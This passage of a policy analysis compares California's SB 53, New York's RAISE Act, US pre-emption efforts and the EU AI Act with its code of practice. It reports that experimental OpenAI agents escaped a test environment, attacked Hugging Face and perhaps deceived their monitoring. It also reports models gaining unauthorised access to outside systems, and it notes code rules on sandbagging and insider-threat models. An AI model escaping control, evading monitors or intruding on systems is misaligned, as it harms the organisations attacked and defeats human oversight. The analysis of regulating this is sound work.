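New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Her memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with California's, according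 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original test for coverage combined training compute with a training cost above $100 million, and the amendments replaced the cost requirement with a revenue requirement, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendments also changed the penalty cap, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives the new figure.

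| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster |
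| State bodies | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Department of Financial Services writes rules and enforces them |

New York also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. It is less clear whether the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among the act's provisions, but a wiki is weak authority. New York's general labour law does protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

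The two laws may diverge again. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### How a federal rule can stand in for California's

Under SB 53, California can accept another authority's rules, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as having met the state's reporting duty.

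California keeps control in two ways. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, and the attorney general can seek the usual penalty. If the federal standard falls below California's, the office must withdraw the designation. Because guidance documents are included, non-binding federal guidance could become enforceable through state law against any company that chose to rely on it.

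California accepts that it may learn less in exchange for less duplication. The federal standard need not require any report to the state, so an incident could be reported only to the federal government. The review framework under the June 2026 order looks like a poor candidate for designation, since the published order concerns access to models before release, not incidents afterwards.

This recognition is one-way, because the federal government gives California's reports no special status. The office also cannot designate a foreign rule, so a company that has already reported an incident to the European Commission must still report it in California. A legislature could easily extend the design by replacing "federal" with a list of trusted authorities, while keeping the test of equivalence and the power to withdraw a designation.

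### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

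The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments, and that it missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified. If OpenAI is right, that is a reason for a rule covering the whole industry, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own testing was unsafe.

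The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance statute, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are much older than SB 53.

SB 53 fits the facts poorly. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is far below the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring, but it would have to prove that this materially increased catastrophic risk and that the experimental models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The state probably has a stronger claim under SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. A breach of SB 53 could also count as an "unlawful"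 practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Remedies are another reason to use the older laws. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for a breach of its safety duties, but it expressly leaves remedies under other laws intact. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a small penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. This would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, though it could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

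### The attempt to displace state law

Congress can pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws by statute because, under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do this alone. Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, instead directs agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP identifies the main tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' federal broadband funding. To win in court, the department must show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by placing an excessive burden on interstate commerce.

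The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The main court fight has been over Colorado's law, which began as a measure against discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case. Even a federal victory there would not settle whether California can require safety plans from frontier developers.

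One argument for a single national rule is that developers offer much the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere didn't elect its legislators. The order warns of "50 discordant" state standards. Another argument is that bioweapons and cyberattacks are national-security problems, and federal agencies have classified information and testing staff that states lack. SB 53 doesn't give California its own testers, so the state mostly sees what companies write about themselves.

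But the patchwork facing frontier developers currently consists of two state laws with largely the same definitions. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and points to its 72-hour reporting deadline. A company can meet both that deadline and California's ordinary one by reporting to both states within 72 hours. The burden would grow if more states passed their own versions or if New York's regulator wrote very different rules, so the patchwork argument is more convincing about future burdens than current ones.

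Supporters of state action can point out that if these laws disappeared, no federal statute would impose comparable duties on developers for biological weapons or loss of control. The federal review framework is voluntary and unpublished, and the order behind it deals only with cyber capabilities. In SB 53, the California legislature made safety reporting mandatory because it found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers.

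State enforcement also has support in both parties. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June over alleged harms from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first such suit led by a state. Pennsylvania's attorney general, also a Republican, joined a coalition seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A national rule with equivalent duties would be better than 50 sets of state duties, but pre-emption without such duties would mostly remove the ones that exist.

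### Congress before and after the midterms

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The most developed attempt at pre-emption since then is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports, and require audits of the leading labs twice a year. Those audits would go further than SB 53, whose sponsors dropped audits to get it passed.

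House Democrats rejected the compromise within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A freeze on laws about AI development would directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might also stop a suit like Bonta's, which uses general law to challenge how a company develops models, depending on the exact wording.

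In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but sees an opening for a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. A bill that pre-empts state laws and offers little in return now looks much harder to pass. Strong federal duties look more likely, but Trump can veto a bill that imposes them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Unpassed bills from the current Congress lapse in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

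One of those bills is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw AI systems far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

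Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a less drastic plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan goes far beyond SB 53, which lets a company train and release a model it has itself assessed as dangerous, as long as the company follows its framework and reports honestly.

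David Sacks, who helped put the no-licensing clause into the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The objection has some force, because outside testing and resident evaluators cost money whatever a company's size and so burden a new competitor more than Anthropic. Officials who can block training may also listen most to the companies they already know. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would spare small companies much of the cost. The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would first slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

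## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Like the California and New York laws, the EU's AI Act lets a developer release a frontier model without asking permission. But the European Commission's AI Office can then demand documents, test the model and order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. California's SB 53 gives the state's attorney general none of these powers.

### Which models carry the heavier duties

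The Act sets some duties for every general-purpose model on the EU market and adds more for models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

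Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. A model below the threshold can still qualify if tests show such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the heavier duties by staying just below the threshold.

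The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days. At a steady pace, the run would cross the threshold on day 20, but the company would know this from its plan, so the two weeks could start before training begins.

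The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. A company whose training was inefficient might, for instance, submit test results far behind those of the leading models. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the class. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons and wait another six months after each refusal. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

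The European Commission estimates in a question-and-answer document that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and says a handful of companies develop such models. That number is likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, it will have many more models to supervise. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

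### What developers have to do

Providers, the Act's word for companies that develop a model and put it on the market, must keep technical documentation for the AI Office on matters such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. They must also give companies that build products on the model documents explaining its abilities and limits. Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content. A table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists developers of free and open-source models as exempt from both sets of documentation but not from the copyright duties. They lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk.

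Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
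- It must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on, since a thief could take the weights by hacking a server or by walking into a data centre.

Each of these duties takes up only a few lines of the regulation, which doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay. The Commission has since published a template for incident reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, and the code of practice supplies much of the remaining detail. The brevity lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also means the AI Office would have to establish what counts as adequate cybersecurity before it could fine a company for falling short.

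### Foreign developers and companies that modify a model

A foreign developer that offers a model in the EU must appoint a representative there, who holds the documentation and deals with the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt from this duty too, unless they have systemic risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modification would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over half the estimated total for GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

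Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the one-third test is only indicative and that a modifier who meets it has duties only for the modification. The test does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Under the guidelines, a company also counts as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU after the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. This prevents a model from entering the market with nobody responsible for it, but the company may not know how the model was trained. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

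### What the digital omnibus delayed

The rules for general-purpose models follow a different timetable from the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device. News coverage often confuses the two, particularly since the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

| Date | Rules for models | Rules for uses and products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models | |
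| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | Labelling rules for AI-generated content begin |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | |
| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

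The providers of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B have until August 2027 to comply because they released these models before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that cutoff, on 7 August, so the longer deadline does not apply to it.

The postponement came in the "digital omnibus on AI", formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. Its preamble attributes a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to delays in technical standards and national authorities. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025.

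The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so they don't depend on national authorities in the same way. The omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, the fines or the August 2027 deadline for older models. But it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal approval, so the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

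The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. When the office investigates these products, its officials can enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply. The Act does not give officials the same right to enter premises when they investigate only a model. Even for products, the right covers only premises inside the EU, so inspectors could visit an American developer's Dublin office but not its San Francisco headquarters.

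### From a request to a recall

The Yicai article lists the AI Office's four main powers over general-purpose models. The Office can request documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model, and demand access to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk (Article 92). It can require a company to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the company, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million.

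Testing a frontier model takes specialists, and the AI Office has few. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget process, so the office could still receive very little.

The office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers letters titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the office, describes supervision until these requests as very cooperative.

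Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions how they comply with copyright rules. A company that doesn't answer a first request can expect a second, and it risks a fine if it ignores that too.

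So far the office has mostly asked questions. As of early December, there were no press reports of a fine or of an order to restrict or recall a model.

### Do the rules reach experiments inside a laboratory?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers. According to the Yicai article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint seems to be about timing.

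The Commission then hardened its tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and noted that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend.

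In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, and insufficient information is one of the legal grounds for demanding access to a model.

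The companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that it regulates models on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. If an experimental model escapes from a test in California and nobody in the EU can buy it, it is hard to see which duty its developer has broken.

The Commission could reply in two ways. First, Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, so how the company developed a model becomes relevant once the model is on the market. Second, the guidelines treat the original developer's later changes as part of one lifecycle, so an experimental version of a model already on sale might count as the same model. Both replies depend on a link between the escaped agents and a model available in Europe. Cornelißen notes that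 the Commission declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

I expect the Commission to win this argument for experiments on variants of released models, but to lose it for an entirely new, unreleased model.

### Mythos and a regulator whose subjects are abroad

The Commission began seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before it had any enforcement powers. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* recounts that in May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the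 Commission access to a new model. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But an ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times: "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the main unresolved issue was how ENISA would keep the model secure.

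The offer also went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. ENISA would have used Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in European systems, not to check whether Anthropic had met its duties under Article 55.

Eleven days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that, for many Europeans, this confirmed an old fear that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology they depend on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the ban a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed more European digital autonomy.

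The AI Office's new powers would help it get access to a model from a reluctant company, since refusing access to a model on the EU market can now lead to a fine. They would help much less if an American export order forbade that access. A developer facing both demands would probably obey the US government, which can reach its staff, offices and data centres. The Commission could then fine the developer or restrict the model in Europe, but the export order would already have cut Europeans off from it. The powers also may not cover a model that its developer shares with only a few chosen partners, if none is in the EU.

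### The charge that the Act slows innovation

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the omnibus. The omnibus partly vindicates the critics, at least on high-risk uses, where the EU now accepts that the burden was too heavy.

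The case against the model rules is weaker. The heaviest duties fall on companies that can spend tens of millions of euros on a training run, and the one-third test exempts nearly everyone who adapts an existing model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents that test as a way to balance innovation and regulation. Virkkunen has argued that legal certainty helps companies "to innovate with confidence", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Her argument is plausible for the definitions, which are now fairly precise, but less so for Article 55, where a company must guess what the AI Office will consider adequate.

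Critics also point to products that reach Europe late or not at all, but the best-known cases from 2024 have causes other than the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for delaying its AI features, and Meta withheld some models amid a dispute over data protection. Both cases came before the AI Act's duties for models began. Those duties have been enforceable for only four months, so it is too early to see their effect on investment or launches.

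The US government has objected for longer than that. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That April, the US mission to the EU reportedly wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, though his main targets were digital taxes and laws on online platforms and markets. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

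If this pressure influenced the omnibus, it did little for American frontier developers. The EU delayed rules that affect thousands of European businesses and kept those that apply mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The American complaint has also become harder to make since June, when the US Commerce Department, not the Commission, cut off European customers' access to two frontier models.

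## The EU code of practice, a voluntary code attached to a binding law

The AI Act describes each of its four duties for developers of systemic-risk models in a few lines. The EU's code of practice expands these into a 40-page procedure with tests, reports and deadlines. No company has to sign the code, but most of the leading American developers have signed.

### Thirteen drafters and 1,400 participants

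Article 56 of the EU AI Act required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, taking international approaches into account. The office had 13 independent experts draft the code. Nine of them, led by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the safety and security chapter. The other four wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to all general-purpose models.

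Drafting began in July 2024. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

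The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final code has ten. The experts could have merged commitments without removing any duties, so the lower number does not prove that they weakened the code. They also decided against performance indicators, which might have let outsiders compare companies numerically, and tightened the reporting commitments instead.

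Companies complained about the burden, while two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers had too much influence, partly because they got their own workshops with the chairs. ALLAI objected in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that industry safety practices often leave out fundamental rights or treat them as a purely technical matter. The four risks that the final text requires every signatory to assess do not include discrimination or privacy, which appear only among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks.

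Much of the code resembles what companies were already promising. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading developers' own documents and found that most measures had a precedent at five or more companies. Critics can take this as a sign of industry influence, but it also suggests that the experts chose measures companies could carry out, which matters because signing the code is voluntary.

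### From safety framework to release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that begin well before a model's release. The developer first writes a safety framework, its standing plan for finding and limiting systemic risks. The framework describes when the developer will run quick tests during development, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. The developer must also include a forecast of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

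The framework must also cover whether and how governments or other outsiders influence decisions to release a model. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the US government's request, so an up-to-date framework should disclose such arrangements to the AI Office.

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 March that a planned model will cross the compute threshold, and aims to release it in September. The company has until 29 March to finalise its framework, and must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

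Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The first three roughly match California's list of catastrophic risks, but that list has no equivalent to manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

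The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, partly by testing the model. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so the testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the scenario. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

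Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a half-hearted search. A company that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

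The company makes that judgement by comparing its results with risk tiers it has defined itself. A tier might be "gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The company adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

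This goes further than California's SB 53, which has no such rule. But the company still decides what counts as acceptable. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release, although the office can challenge the company's reasoning afterwards.

Companies must also protect the model from theft. Their security has to withstand at least a group comparable to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It also has to withstand insider threats, which can include the model itself. This commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so more Western models may become exempt as open Chinese models improve.

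By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company may omit only what national security law requires it to omit. An American company might therefore have to leave out the results of the NSA's classified cyber tests, even though the report is supposed to cover the same danger.

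A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore see the complete evidence only after the model is on sale, whereas the US framework gives officials access to the model before even selected partners get it.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Finalise the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
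| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Send the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
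| Report a death | 10 days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Follow up on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Send the final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model played a role. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A full analysis of the cause can follow.

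An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall under the five-day deadline if the experimental agents counted as a model covered by the Act.

### What a signature is worth

Signing gives a company a clearer target than the Act does. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that it should also bring less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission explains that these benefits cover only the chapters a company signs, so a company that leaves out the copyright chapter must show by other means that it meets its copyright duties. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office promised that for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

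The Commission found the code adequate in an opinion on 1 August 2025, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code, unlike the EU's planned harmonised technical standards, gives no presumption of compliance.

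Suppose the Commission thinks a developer's cybersecurity is too weak. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the law would presume its security adequate, and the Commission would have to overcome that presumption. If it had followed the code instead, it could offer that as evidence, but the Commission could still find that the Act required more. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following measures it had called adequate in its own opinion, so the code probably protects developers more than the legal wording suggests.

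A company that does not sign the code can prove compliance in other ways, but the AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, made the code hard to avoid. Mätzler interprets the requests to mean that the office expects each provider either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the office keeps to this position, companies that do not sign will face much the same requirements as signatories, with less certainty about how to meet them.

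### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced about 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed in full. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that xAI supported that chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

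Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission answers that a voluntary code cannot add obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones, which is legally correct. But Meta's objection becomes stronger if the AI Office measures all companies against the code, because details such as five random samples per test are not in Article 55.

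The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, its list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21. Eight signatories were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gives no reason, but none of the eight was a frontier developer. Meta was still absent, and xAI had still signed only one chapter. The list included none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

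### Whether signatories keep their commitments

Outsiders can check only part of this, because companies send the full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The most useful recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so harsh grades are to be expected. The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Still, its grades for safety frameworks allow a rough comparison.

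| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | No | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F |
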